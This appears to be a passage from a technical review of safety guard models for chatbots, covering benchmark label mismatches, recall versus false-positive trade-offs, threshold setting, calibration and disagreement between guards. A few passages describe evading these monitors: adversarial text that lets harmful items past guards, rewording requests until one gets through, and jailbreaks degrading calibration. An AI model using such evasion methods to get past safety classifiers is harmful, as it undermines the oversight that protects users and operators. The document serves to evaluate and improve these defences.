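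Perspective scores how offensive a text is, whereas most guard models check for requests that would lead a chatbot to do harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* excludes a multilingual relative of RealToxicityPrompts for this reason. Someone who only swears at the chatbot hasn't asked it for anything, so Astroware's guard should let the message through under its own policy.

Llama Guard 4 has the same problem in this benchmark. More than half of the harmful items carry a harassment label, but Meta's policy has no category for harassment or profanity. The guard caught 19% of the harassment and 12% of the profanity, compared with 81% of the violence and 82% of the suicide and self-harm material. The policy mismatch explains much of this difference more simply than keyword matching, which Harsh and colleagues suspect causes the guard to miss implicit harm.

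Policy mismatch does not explain the low score of gpt-oss-safeguard, which received policies written for the benchmark's own categories and still caught only 37% of the violent items. Either those policies were badly worded for this model or it made many real errors.

Larger guards are no safer as measured by recall, which is hardly correlated with size across the 14 models ($r = 0.21$, $p = 0.48$). The models also differ in training data, policy and architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

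### Labels from published rules

Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) based the labels in *POLY-GUARD* on rules that organisations have published. They collected more than 150 documents from eight domains, including platform guidelines, codes of conduct and the EU's AI Act, and extracted over 1,000 rules. Language models with little safety training then wrote examples that broke each rule. For each harmful example, the team also generated a harmless one on the same topic that complies with the rule. The benchmark has over 100,000 items, roughly half of them harmful.

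Kang and colleagues tested 19 guards, including commercial moderation endpoints. On the social media rules, precision averaged 70% and recall 48%. They call this a conservative bias, meaning that the guards limit false flags but miss more harmful content. The description fits only loosely, because 30% of the flags from a guard with 70% precision are false, and random flagging would already give 50% precision in a test where half of the items are harmful.

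On particular subjects, some guards instead flagged too much harmless content. On the rules for legal practice, Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 66% but an F1 of only 57%. F1 lies between precision and recall, so precision must have been lower than recall in at least part of the legal material. WildGuard had nearly the same recall there (64%) but an F1 of 76%. Meta's ban on specialised legal advice is a likely cause, because it would lead Llama Guard 4 to flag harmless twins that ask a proper legal question.

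Many of the misses also look like policy mismatches. On Instagram's rules, the guards' average F1 was 0.72 for hate speech and 0.27 for misrepresenting one's identity. Every developer of guard models considers hate speech, but few have a category for impersonation.

### Llama Guard 3 as a teacher

Two of the better measurements of Llama Guard 3 are by-products of a project to train smaller classifiers. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) used the 8-billion-parameter version to label about 97,000 prompts, then trained much smaller models to reproduce the labels. To compare these models with Llama Guard 3, they needed a test set with labels that didn't come from Llama Guard 3, so they assembled 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts from public benchmarks.

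| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 4,241 | 1,520 | 5,761 |
| Harmless prompts | 29 | 571 | 600 |

Llama Guard 3 had a recall of 73.6% and a false-positive rate of 4.8%. The test included only 600 harmless prompts, so the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from 3.2% to 6.5%. The rate was 6.8% in an earlier run, in which the team chose its teacher.

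The policy mismatch should be smaller here than in the four-dataset benchmark. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues grouped their labels into seven categories based on the MLCommons hazards, which also underlie Llama Guard's policy, and dropped items that fitted none of them. The guard still missed more than a quarter of the harmful prompts. Some of these misses may come from errors in the grouping, which nobody has checked against human judgment.

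The student model that flagged the fewest harmless prompts has a sixteenth of the teacher's parameters. It flagged 23 of the 600 harmless prompts and caught 70.8% of the harmful ones. Its number of false flags differs from the teacher's by six, which is well within chance. An even smaller student caught 77.1% of the harmful prompts, more than the teacher, but flagged 62 harmless ones. These results suggest that the students differ from the teacher mainly in how readily they flag prompts.

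### A comparison of guards and moderation endpoints

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes a test done in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the guards tested. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, says it carried out the analysis independently and describes the result as less than a full benchmark. NVIDIA's involvement is a reason to look at the choice of datasets as well as the scores, although all three datasets are public and none is NVIDIA's.

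Each model classified the same 7,232 prompts. Of these, 1,699 came from WildGuardTest and 5,083 from ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a public chatbot. The other 450 came from XSTest, which has 250 harmless prompts containing alarming words and 200 contrasting unsafe prompts. The headline score is the average of the F1 scores on the three sets, weighted equally, so one XSTest prompt counts about as much as eleven ToxicChat prompts.

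Artificial Analysis ran Llama Guard, Qwen3Guard and OpenAI's endpoint with their built-in policies and put the prompts in each guard's native format. For gpt-oss-safeguard, ShieldGemma and Granite Guardian, which accept rules at run time, it wrote a broad policy and used it unchanged for all three datasets. ShieldGemma therefore received a single guideline covering weapons, fraud, privacy abuse and hate, a wider range than Google's four published rules cover. The policy for gpt-oss-safeguard classes a steamy scene between consenting adults as safe. If a dataset's annotators marked such a prompt as toxic, the guard would lose a point for following its policy.

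Artificial Analysis found no single best guard model. Some caught more harmful prompts but also blocked more harmless ones, while others caught fewer harmful prompts and blocked fewer harmless ones. It recommends the stricter models for uses such as clinical tools and child safety, and the more lenient ones for consumer chat and creative work.

### One guard, many scores

Llama Guard 4 appears in most of these tests, and its recall ranges from 3% to 92%.

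| Test | What makes an item harmful | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, 103 prompts | It is on a list of harmful requests | 92% | 96% |
| Poly-Guard, cybersecurity | It breaks a rule from security frameworks | 76% | 84% |
| Meta's English responses | It breaks Meta's policy | 69% | 61% |
| BeaverTails, 11,553 items | Human annotators marked it | 63% | 77% |
| RealToxicityPrompts, 67,521 snippets | Perspective scored it above 0.5 | 22% | 33% |
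| Poly-Guard, data protection | It breaks a rule from the EU's GDPR | 3% | 6% |

#### Labels

Most of this spread comes from differences in what the labels mean. Meta never trained the guard to enforce data protection law, so its 3% recall on the GDPR rules is weak evidence of its accuracy under its own policy. The mismatch calculation from the previous section applies to every row except Meta's own.

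Harsh and colleagues also relabelled RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 and rescored the same verdicts, so only the cut-off for the labels changed. As the higher thresholds narrowed the definition of harm, Qwen3Guard's recall rose from 71% to 92% and its precision fell from 97% to 34%. Its false-positive rate, calculated from these figures, rose from about 25% to 58%.

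Human labels can be just as debatable. Astroware's team reviewed 1,420 items on which its guard had disagreed with a benchmark, and decided that the benchmark was wrong in 51.5% of them, and in 77% of the apparent misses. For example, benchmarks had labelled "Tell me a joke about men" and a request for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you" as harmful. Correcting the labels lowered the smaller HaloGuard's false-negative rate from 9.5% to 3.1%.

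The correction is too generous to count as an independent result because Astroware judged the disputed items by its own policy. What it calls a mislabel may only be a difference between two policies. For example, an annotator who thinks jokes about men are demeaning hasn't made a mistake. However, the team attributed only 3% of its false flags to benchmark errors.

#### Class balance

F1 also depends on the share of test items that are harmful. A guard that catches 80% of harmful prompts and flags 5% of harmless ones would have an F1 of 0.65 on ToxicChat, where about 7% of prompts are toxic, and 0.86 on XSTest, where 44% are unsafe. On a set with no harmless prompts, its F1 would be 0.89, because every flag would be correct.

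The share of harmful prompts in a test helps to explain why *HaloGuard 1.0* reports an F1 of 98.0 for Llama Guard 4 on SimpleSafetyTests and 51.3 on ToxicChat. SimpleSafetyTests contains only harmful prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100. The share also explains the 99.3% precision that da Cruz Filho and colleagues report for Llama Guard 3, because their test has almost ten harmful prompts for each harmless one. With the same error rates and one harmful message in a thousand, precision would be 1.5%.

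#### Prompt format

A guard built from a language model expects its input in a particular template, and testers sometimes change it. This may have affected the results of Kang and colleagues, who report that the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 beats the 8-billion-parameter version, with an average F1 of 0.485 against 0.423. They take this as evidence that scale doesn't guarantee better moderation. But the small model's recall and F1 are both close to 50% in every domain, which is what random guessing would score on a balanced test. The same model was clearly not guessing in the test by da Cruz Filho and colleagues, where it flagged 11.5% of the harmless prompts and sorted the harmful ones into categories about as well as the larger version. A faulty template could make a working guard perform no better than chance, but so could other faults.

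A guard's score depends on context even when the template is correct. Most guards tested in Poly-Guard did better on conversations than on single statements or instructions, with F1 more than five points higher on average in the code and cybersecurity domains. The extra turns often make the user's intention clearer.

Another choice of format is how to treat a third label. *HaloGuard 1.0* lists the largest Qwen3Guard at 68.8 on OpenAI's moderation data, 15 points behind Astroware's smaller model. That score counts the third label, "controversial", as unsafe. With the permissive reading from the first section, the gap shrinks to about two points.

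#### Training on the test's source

Astroware seeded its training data with material from the training portions of WildGuard, ToxicChat and two other benchmarks, and kept the test portions out. This is accepted practice, but it teaches a guard the style of a dataset and the habits of its annotators, which guards trained on other data don't learn. The larger HaloGuard has its biggest leads over the best rival on ToxicChat (8.9 points) and WildGuardTest (7.3 points), both from benchmarks whose training portions Astroware used.

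The smaller HaloGuard beats the best PolyGuard model by about four points on the seven English benchmarks, but its F1 of 86.1 is one point behind on PolyGuardPrompts, a multilingual test released with PolyGuard. Neither PolyGuard nor its test is related to the work of Kang and colleagues. In Astroware's own multilingual test, the smaller HaloGuard missed almost no harmful English prompts but flagged 22.1% of harmless ones, compared with 4.3% on the seven benchmarks. It flagged 68.5% of harmless prompts in a group of Indian languages. The larger model's figures are harder to use, because *HaloGuard 1.0* gives its false-positive rate on the seven benchmarks as 4.7% in one table and 3.5% in another.

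#### Attack content

Some tests contain plain requests, while others wrap the request in text designed to fool the guard. Kang and colleagues added adversarial text to harmful items that five leading guards had all flagged. The average percentage of these items that then got past each guard ranged from 20% to 93%. The share of adversarial items in a benchmark can therefore change recall substantially, even if the labels and topics stay the same.

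### Harmless prompts near the boundary

*HaloGuard 1.0* describes two kinds of false positive, which helps explain why false-positive rates vary. A boundary false positive is a flag on a harmless prompt that shares its subject or vocabulary with a harmful one, such as a question about laboratory safety or the history of terrorism. A baseline false positive is a flag on an everyday request unrelated to any forbidden subject. For example, an early version of Astroware's guard flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" because its training data contained harmful prompts in Chinese but no harmless ones.

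The two errors call for different training data. Most benchmarks measure boundary errors, because developers want hard cases. XSTest consists of such cases, and the harmless examples in Poly-Guard are built to closely resemble their harmful counterparts. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues weighted their 600 harmless prompts towards text that looks like a violation, so the 4.8% error rate they measured for Llama Guard 3 is probably higher than its rate on everyday messages. ToxicChat comes closest to everyday use because it consists of real messages, about 93% of them benign, but people trying out a public demonstration may not behave like a bank's customers.

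Most of the harmless items in the four-dataset benchmark happen to lie near the boundary with harmful ones. All 35,938 have a Perspective score of 0.5 or less, the cutoff for counting as harmless, but only 7,479 score 0.3 or less. The other 79% score between 0.3 and 0.5, so Qwen3Guard's false-positive rate of 46% mostly reflects moderately offensive text. On the 7,479 mildest snippets, the rate was about 25%, which is still very high.

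### Is recall the critical measure?

Harsh and colleagues rank guards by recall because they consider missing harmful content riskier than flagging safe content. They give the same reason for counting Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe. The trade-off looks favorable in their benchmark, where counting the label as unsafe catches about 16,200 more harmful items and adds about 14,100 false flags.

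With the million messages from the first section, of which 1,000 are harmful, the trade looks very different.

| Qwen3Guard on a million messages | Harmful messages caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "Controversial" counted as unsafe | 840 | about 460,000 |
| "Controversial" counted as safe | 468 | about 69,000 |

The extra 372 catches now come with about 390,000 false flags, or more than 1,000 for each extra catch. A service that refused every flagged message would reject almost half of its users' harmless messages. Real traffic is milder than these snippets, so there would be fewer false flags in practice. But even if the false-positive rates were a tenth as high, each extra catch would still come with about 100 false flags.

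Whether recall should come first depends on the harm. A company might well accept 1,000 mistaken refusals to keep one person from getting instructions that would help them build a biological weapon. Hardly anyone would accept that many to stop one insult, and insults and other offensive language make up most of the harmful material in this benchmark.

Prioritizing recall is reasonable when a flag has minor consequences, as in the first-stage screens that OpenAI uses for biology and self-harm. If a flag leads directly to a refusal, the false-positive rate matters at least as much, because it applies to nearly all traffic.

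### What a ranking is worth

A benchmark can show which of several guards agrees best with one set of labels, and that ranking sometimes holds on other benchmarks. WildGuard has a higher F1 than Llama Guard 4 in the four-dataset benchmark, on six of the seven sets in *HaloGuard 1.0*, and in 11 of the 12 result columns that Kang and colleagues report, even though these tests use quite different labels. WildGuard is therefore a reasonable first guard to try for someone who needs a general filter for English prompts and has no particular policy in mind.

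Other rankings reverse from one test set to another. In the *HaloGuard 1.0* comparison, the largest ShieldGemma beats Llama Guard 4 on four of the seven sets, including ToxicChat by 22 points, and loses on the other three, including HarmBench by 40 points. An average would put Llama Guard 4 ahead, but only because of which seven sets Astroware chose. A company that mainly worries about abusive chat should rank ShieldGemma higher.

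A guard's error rates in a particular product depend on the product's policy and on what its users write, so a company can't get them from a benchmark ranking and has to label a sample of its own traffic. If one message in a thousand is harmful, the company would need to label about 100,000 random messages to find 100 harmful ones. A recall of 80% measured on those 100 would still have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

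## Threshold and calibration experiments

The benchmarks in the previous section mostly compared guards at their default thresholds. Moving a guard's threshold changes both its recall and its false-positive rate and can change which of two guards looks better.

### Where the score comes from

A guard model writes its verdict as a word. Before writing each token, a language model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. Llama Guard's verdict depends on the logits for "safe" and "unsafe". ShieldGemma answers a question about whether a text breaks a rule, so its verdict depends on "Yes" and "No". Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, ignore all other tokens and convert the two logits into a probability. If $z_u$ is the logit for "unsafe" and $z_s$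 the logit for "safe", the score is

$$p = \frac{e^{z_u}}{e^{z_u}+e^{z_s}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_u-z_s)}}$$

The score is 0.5 when the logits are equal, and about 0.88 when the logit for "unsafe" is higher by 2.

A moderation endpoint classifies content on the provider's servers. OpenAI's returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category and a yes-or-no verdict, so customers can accept OpenAI's thresholds or apply their own to the scores. Liu and colleagues left such services out of their experiments because the scores do not convert simply into probabilities.

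Another method is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) tried this with QwQ-32B, a general-purpose reasoning model, with its reasoning switched off. At a false-positive rate of 1%, this method caught 10.0% of harmful items on average, compared with 30.6% for token probabilities, and it caught none on five of the nine test sets. This is probably because the model used only a few distinct numbers, so even a small change in the threshold reclassified a large group of items at once.

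A guard that outputs only "safe" or "unsafe" also has a threshold, although users can't see it. The software normally picks the more likely of the two tokens, so the guard outputs "unsafe" when that token's score exceeds 0.5. Two guards with this same threshold can flag very different shares of harmless material, because their training determines how readily their scores exceed 0.5.

### Recall at a fixed false-positive rate

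Chegini and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a guard. They measured its recall at several false-positive rates, both when it wrote out its reasoning before the verdict and when it gave the verdict directly. The figures below are for ToxicChat, the collection of real chatbot messages.

| False-positive rate | Recall, direct verdict | Recall, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
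| 0.1% | 40.1% | 7.2% |
| 1% | 63.0% | 27.3% |
| 3% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| 5% | 85.9% | 74.3% |
| 6.7% (default threshold with reasoning) | Not reported | 88.4% |

Catching each additional harmful message requires more false flags than the one before. With direct verdicts, raising the false-positive rate from 0.1% to 1% adds 23 percentage points of recall. Raising it from 3% to 5%, an increase more than twice as large, adds less than 9 points. The first row is the least certain because 0.1% of the harmless messages in this test is only a handful.

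At the default threshold, reasoning raises accuracy on ToxicChat from 86.7% with direct verdicts to 92.6%, and average accuracy across nine test sets from 76.9% to 80.6%. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, average recall is lower with reasoning (13.8%) than with direct verdicts (40.0%).

Part of the explanation is that the two default thresholds sit at different points on the curves. The default for direct verdicts was poorly placed. The accuracy figure implies that the guard flagged roughly 14% of ToxicChat's harmless messages at that threshold, about twice as many as with reasoning.

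Reasoning also pushes scores towards 0 or 1, even when the verdict is wrong. Chegini and colleagues stopped a model after each token of its reasoning and recorded the score. The score for one harmless message rose from 9% to 99% by the end. To bring false positives down to 1%, the threshold has to be set above confident mistakes like this one, which leaves many harmful messages below it.

The size of the reversal varies a lot between models. For Qwen2.5-14B, a general-purpose model without guard training, reasoning raised average accuracy from 79.4% to 81.9% but lowered recall at a 1% false positive rate slightly, from 32.6% to 30.4%. For DeepSeek-R1, direct verdicts were better on both measures.

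Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, found that F1 can hide a similar gap. LeanGuard, Na's small guard that gives verdicts without reasoning first, had an average F1 of 82.9, compared with 82.05 for a reasoning guard three times its size. At a false-positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard's recall was 44.8% and the reasoning guard's was 10.1%. The guards have different architectures, so reasoning may not account for the whole gap. Rescaling the scores couldn't close the gap, because recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on the order in which a guard ranks items, and rescaling doesn't change that order.

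Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) explain in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* that false-positive rates should be matched because any monitor catches more by flagging more. They tested Latent Guard, a classifier that reads a chatbot's internal activations and that its developers had reported performed as well as or better than Llama Guard 3. Mishra and colleagues set each classifier's threshold so that it flagged as many harmless prompts as the chatbot itself refused, typically 4.5%. Llama Guard 3 then caught about 40% of harmful prompts and Latent Guard about 23%. They also used reworded prompts designed to mislead classifiers, so the thresholds may not be the only reason for the different result.

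### A threshold from costs

If a score is a true probability of harm, decision theory gives the threshold directly. Let $C_F$ be the cost of a false alarm and $C_M$ the cost of a miss. Flagging an item with probability $p$ of being harmful has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_F$, and letting it through has an expected cost of $p\,C_M$. Flagging is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

The hidden threshold of 0.5 is therefore right only if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad.

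Suppose a false alarm is a loss of 1 unit and a miss is a loss of 99. The threshold is then $1/(1+99) = 0.01$. If 100 messages each have a 2% chance of being harmful, flagging them all gives an expected loss of 98 units from false alarms, while passing them all gives an expected loss of 198 units from misses. The service should therefore flag them, even though each one is almost certainly harmless. At a 1% chance, both choices have an expected loss of 99 units, and below that the service should let the messages through.

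The rule fails when the scores are not calibrated. A guard is calibrated if about 1% of the items it scores at 0.01 are harmful, and likewise for every other score. Suppose the guard is overconfident and the difference between its logits is always twice what it should be. A message that it scores at 0.01 then has a 9% chance of being harmful. Passing that message has an expected loss of 9 units, compared with 0.9 for flagging it, but the rule still passes messages scored just below 0.01. To apply the rule correctly, the service would need a threshold of about 0.0001 for this guard.

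A score calibrated on a balanced benchmark is also far too high for a service where one message in a thousand is harmful. If each kind of message looks the same on the service as on the benchmark, the odds of harm at a given score are 999 times lower on the service. A benchmark score of about 0.91 then corresponds to a real probability of 0.01. Someone who believes a miss is 99 times worse than a false alarm should flag messages at or above that probability, which means setting the threshold at about 0.91. Setting it at 0.01 would flag far more harmless traffic.

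### How well calibrated guards are

What appears to be the first broad study of calibration in guard models is that of Liu and colleagues, who tested nine of them on 12 public benchmarks. They sorted verdicts into bins by confidence, meaning the probability that the guard gave to the label it chose. In each bin they compared average confidence with the share of correct verdicts. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of items in each bin:

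$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

If a guard were 95% confident about every item and correct on 80% of them, its ECE would be 15%. Liu and colleagues regard an ECE above 10% as poor, and all nine guards had an average ECE above that level.

| Guard | Prompts: average ECE (range) | Responses: average ECE (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% (9.0–68.1%) | 22.7% (14.2–29.1%) |
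| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% (12.2–34.7%) | 23.2% (12.8–29.9%) |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% (7.6–33.4%) | 24.0% (11.1–32.3%) |
| WildGuard | 14.4% (4.4–33.8%) | 18.8% (12.8–23.3%) |
| MD-Judge | Not tested | 11.4% (7.7–17.7%) |

The guards were usually too confident. Most verdicts from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90%. Jailbreaks made calibration worse, especially when the guards were classifying prompts. WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% on a set of jailbreak prompts but an expected calibration error (ECE) of 34.9%. Calibration also depended on which chatbot had written the responses. Llama Guard 3's ECE was 17.1% on responses from Qwen and 36.5% on responses from Koala.

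Liu and colleagues traced some of the problem to cues that should have little influence. When they replaced a blank prompt with the single word "unsafe", Llama Guard 3's probability of "safe" fell from 90.5% to 53.1%. When the model classified blank responses, its average probability of "safe" was 62.9% after harmless prompts and 16.4% after harmful ones, so its score for a response depends partly on the prompt.

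Some of the measured overconfidence may be policy mismatch. A guard that is 99% sure that medical advice breaks its policy counts as badly overconfident on a benchmark that labels medical advice safe. Liu and colleagues reduced every taxonomy to safe or unsafe to make the guards comparable, so their ECE figures include such disagreements.

#### Repairing the scores

The simplest repair is temperature scaling, which divides both logits by a constant $T$ before they are converted to a probability. A $T$ above 1 pulls scores towards 0.5. In the example of a guard with doubled logit differences, $T = 2$ would fully correct the scores. Temperature scaling can make the cost rule work, but it doesn't make the guard better at distinguishing harmful items from harmless ones, because it never changes the ranking or the verdict at 0.5.

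Choosing $T$ requires labelled examples. Liu and colleagues chose it on XSTest and used the same value on every other dataset. This lowered Llama Guard 3's average error on responses from 24.0% to 22.0% and left its error on prompts unchanged at 16.1%.

They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It feeds the guard a blank input, then divides each label's probability on a real input by its probability on the blank. This improved average calibration on prompts for most guards but raised WildGuard's average ECE from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 199. On the HarmBench prompts, which are all harmful, its ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1%. On OpenAI's moderation data, which includes many harmless texts, its ECE rose from 33.8% to 58.7%.

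A low ECE on a test with only harmful items may therefore just mean that the guard labels everything unsafe. Even on a mixed test, ECE is little help in judging a threshold of 0.01. With ten equal bins, scores of 0.001 and 0.09 would both fall in the bin for 90–100% confidence in "safe", although the threshold separates them.

#### Later results

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports much better calibration for ResponseGuard, which Na trained to output a probability instead of a word. Its ECE was 4.3%, and temperature scaling lowered it to 1.5%. A competing reasoning guard put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, which left almost no room to adjust its threshold. A guard built from a language model therefore doesn't have to be overconfident, although this is one developer's result for his own guard.

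Good calibration also doesn't imply good accuracy. ResponseGuard was wrong about 17.2% of items, but its error rate fell to 5.5% when Na kept only the half of its verdicts with the highest confidence scores. A service could send the other half to a slower classifier or a human reviewer.

A threshold that works for complete responses may fail when the guard checks a response repeatedly. Na ran ResponseGuard after every sentence and stopped the response once the score reached 0.5. This interrupted 95.0% of harmful responses, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. Na chose this threshold for early interruption and recommends a stricter one where false positives matter more.

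### Thresholds for separate categories

Misses are worse in some categories of harm than in others, so a single threshold for all categories is hard to justify. If failing to flag instructions for a nerve agent is 9,999 times worse than a false alarm, the threshold for that category should be 0.0001. The threshold for insults should be 0.5 if missing an insult is no worse than blocking a harmless message. Separate category scores, such as those from OpenAI's endpoint, let a customer set a different threshold for each category.

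False positives add up across categories. If each of OpenAI's 13 categories wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages, the overall false-positive rate can range from 1% when every category flags the same messages to 13% when no two categories flag the same message. To keep the overall rate at 1%, a customer may need a much lower rate in each category.

Rare categories are also hard to calibrate because they have few examples. If a threshold flags none of 192 harmless items, the true false-positive rate could still be up to about 1.6%, and that bound holds only if future traffic resembles the sample.

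### When a fixed threshold stops working

Traffic often differs from the sample used to set a threshold. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of guards that compare an AI agent's output with other text, one threshold flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either of two models, Luna and Sol. When the request templates and source formats were new, the same threshold flagged 7.8% of Luna's harmless replies and 35.9% of Sol's. The higher threshold also reduced the guard's recall on harmful Luna replies from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

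Mishra and colleagues found a similar failure in a simple classifier trained on a chatbot's activations. They set its threshold using harmless instructions that contained violent or criminal-sounding words. At that threshold, the classifier flagged 59% of harmless prompts written in the style of a jailbreak, while the chatbot refused 4% of them.

A provider can also change the model behind the scores. OpenAI has warned customers in its moderation endpoint guide that it plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, and that custom policies based on category scores may need recalibration. An update can disrupt a customer's filter even if the new model ranks every message in the same order as the old one. For example, if an update squared all the scores, a message that used to score 0.6 would score 0.36, and a filter with a threshold of 0.5 would no longer block it.

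The same problem arises for probes, which are small classifiers that read the activations of the model they guard, because updating that model changes what the probe reads. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) sets out a test that divides the false-positive rate after the update by the rate before it, using the same harmless items and the same threshold. A ratio of 2 or more counts as damage because the guard now blocks too much. A ratio of 0.5 or less also counts as damage because the guard may have stopped flagging harmful items. Customers of a moderation endpoint could run the same test on a stored set of harmless messages, but they would need a second set of harmful ones to check whether recall had changed.

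### Where to put the threshold

Some researchers would set thresholds low because they consider missed harm worse than a false alarm. Harsh and colleagues rank guards by recall for this reason. Chegini and colleagues argue, by contrast, that a classifier that wrongly flags 10% of harmless queries worsens the service for millions of people and may drive them away. They say real deployments often need a false-positive rate below 1%.

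Both positions can be correct for the same guard. The table below applies the direct-verdict results from ToxicChat to a million messages, 1,000 of them harmful, and gives the weighted total of errors, with each false alarm counting as one unit.

| False-positive rate | A miss costs 10 | A miss costs 99 | A miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7,000 | 60,000 | 600,000 |
| 1% | 14,000 | 47,000 | 380,000 |
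| 3% | 32,000 | 52,000 | 257,000 |
| 5% | 51,000 | 64,000 | 191,000 |

The setting with the lowest total loss is 0.1% in the first case, 1% in the second and 5% in the third. When a miss counts as much as 99 false alarms, moving from 0.1% to 1% is worthwhile because it adds about 39 false alarms per extra catch. Moving from 1% to 3% is not worthwhile because it adds about 140 per extra catch.

The best threshold depends as much on the share of harmful messages as on how heavily each error is weighted. If 10,000 of the million messages were harmful and a miss were still weighted at 99 units, the 5% setting would have the lowest total of the four. Two companies that agree on how bad a miss is could therefore still be right to choose different thresholds if different shares of their messages are harmful.

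Accuracy matters too, because a better guard offers settings with lower weighted error totals. With 1,000 harmful messages and a weight of 99 on each miss, the lowest total in the table is about 47,000. The reasoning version of the same guard has higher accuracy at the default threshold, but its lowest total at any published setting is about 72,000.

Experiments cannot determine how to weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a miss. A false alarm mainly hurts the user who asked a legitimate question, while a miss may hurt someone who never used the service. The weighting also depends on what a flag triggers, so a first-stage screen can use a much lower threshold than a classifier whose flags lead to refusals.

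Blocking a harmful request may not prevent the harm, because attackers can reword the request and try again. If a guard with 63% recall judged five rewordings independently, at least one would get through about 90% of the time. With 86% recall, at least one would still get through 53% of the time. Lowering the threshold therefore prevents less harm than the recall figures suggest, unless the service also acts against repeatedly flagged accounts.

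## Experiments on disagreement between guards

Two guards often give different verdicts on the same message. Their policies may differ, or one of them may have made an error, and it's impossible to tell which from the verdicts alone. Researchers have looked for the cause by running several guards on the same items and by running one guard under several policies.

### Strict and loose modes

The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (October 2025) compares the team's own guard with seven others on seven English prompt sets and seven English response sets. Precision and recall plots for four of these sets show that the guards' policies fit some benchmarks much better than others. WildGuard, for example, matched the Aegis labels well but flagged far too much of OpenAI's moderation data. The F1 scores for the four sets show the same pattern.

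| Guard | Aegis (prompts) | OpenAI's set (prompts) | SafeRLHF (responses) | XSTest (responses) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 89.4 | 72.1 | 64.2 | 94.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.5 | 79.5 | 45.2 | 89.8 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion parameters | 70.3 | 82.1 | 44.2 | 86.3 |
| PolyGuard | 90.3 | 74.1 | 63.3 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict mode | 91.4 | 68.8 | 70.5 | 92.1 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose mode | 76.0 | 81.3 | 64.2 | 93.7 |

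WildGuard scores 19 points higher than ShieldGemma on Aegis but 10 points lower on OpenAI's set. WildGuard, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma rank in the same order on both response sets, SafeRLHF and XSTest, but PolyGuard does well on SafeRLHF and badly on XSTest.

The Qwen Team concludes that policies are less consistent for prompts than for responses. It suggests that some benchmark makers let borderline prompts through because the chatbot may still answer them safely, while others want to stop risky prompts before they reach the chatbot. That choice no longer arises once there is a response to judge. The results from Qwen3Guard's two modes are consistent with this hypothesis. Strict mode counts the "controversial" label as unsafe, and loose mode counts it as safe. Switching between them changes the F1 of the 8-billion-parameter guard by an average of 7.5 points across the seven prompt sets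 and 1.8 points across the seven response sets.

#### What "controversial" means

The Qwen Team did not ask people which items they found controversial. It split its training data in half and trained two models on each half, with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one model flagged more readily than the other. Both models then labelled the other half of the data, and any item on which they disagreed became "controversial". The label therefore marks items near the boundary between safe and unsafe, where a small change in training reverses the verdict. (Anyone who wants to repeat the procedure should know that the report contradicts itself about which proportions make a model stricter.)

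#### Why the better mode changes

Let $F$ be the number of items that the guard flags in loose mode, $H$ the number that the benchmark labels harmful, and $TP$ the number in both groups. Loose mode then has an F1 of $2TP/(F+H)$. Strict mode adds $n$ controversial items to the flags. If the benchmark labels a share $s$ of them harmful, then

$$F_1^{\text{strict}} = \frac{2\,(TP + s\,n)}{F + n + H}$$

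This is higher than the loose score exactly when $s$ is more than half of the loose F1. On Aegis the loose F1 is 76.0%, so strict mode scores higher if the benchmark labels more than 38% of the controversial prompts harmful. On OpenAI's set the loose F1 is 81.3%, so the threshold is about 41%. Strict mode scored higher on Aegis and lower on OpenAI's set, so the share must be above 38% on Aegis and below 41% on OpenAI's set. Aegis may have stricter labels, or its borderline prompts may be more harmful.

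*YuFeng-XGuard*, a paper from Alibaba, reports a repeat test of the same guard. Strict mode again scored higher than loose mode on Aegis (88.7 to 81.8), and loose mode again scored higher on OpenAI's set (81.1 to 68.1).

#### What the extra label gains

The Qwen Team also trained a 4-billion-parameter version without the third label. It scored 86.1 on Aegis and 70.2 on OpenAI's set. The version with the label scored 90.9 on Aegis in strict mode and 80.2 on OpenAI's set in loose mode, so the label adds 5 to 10 points if the user knows which mode to use.

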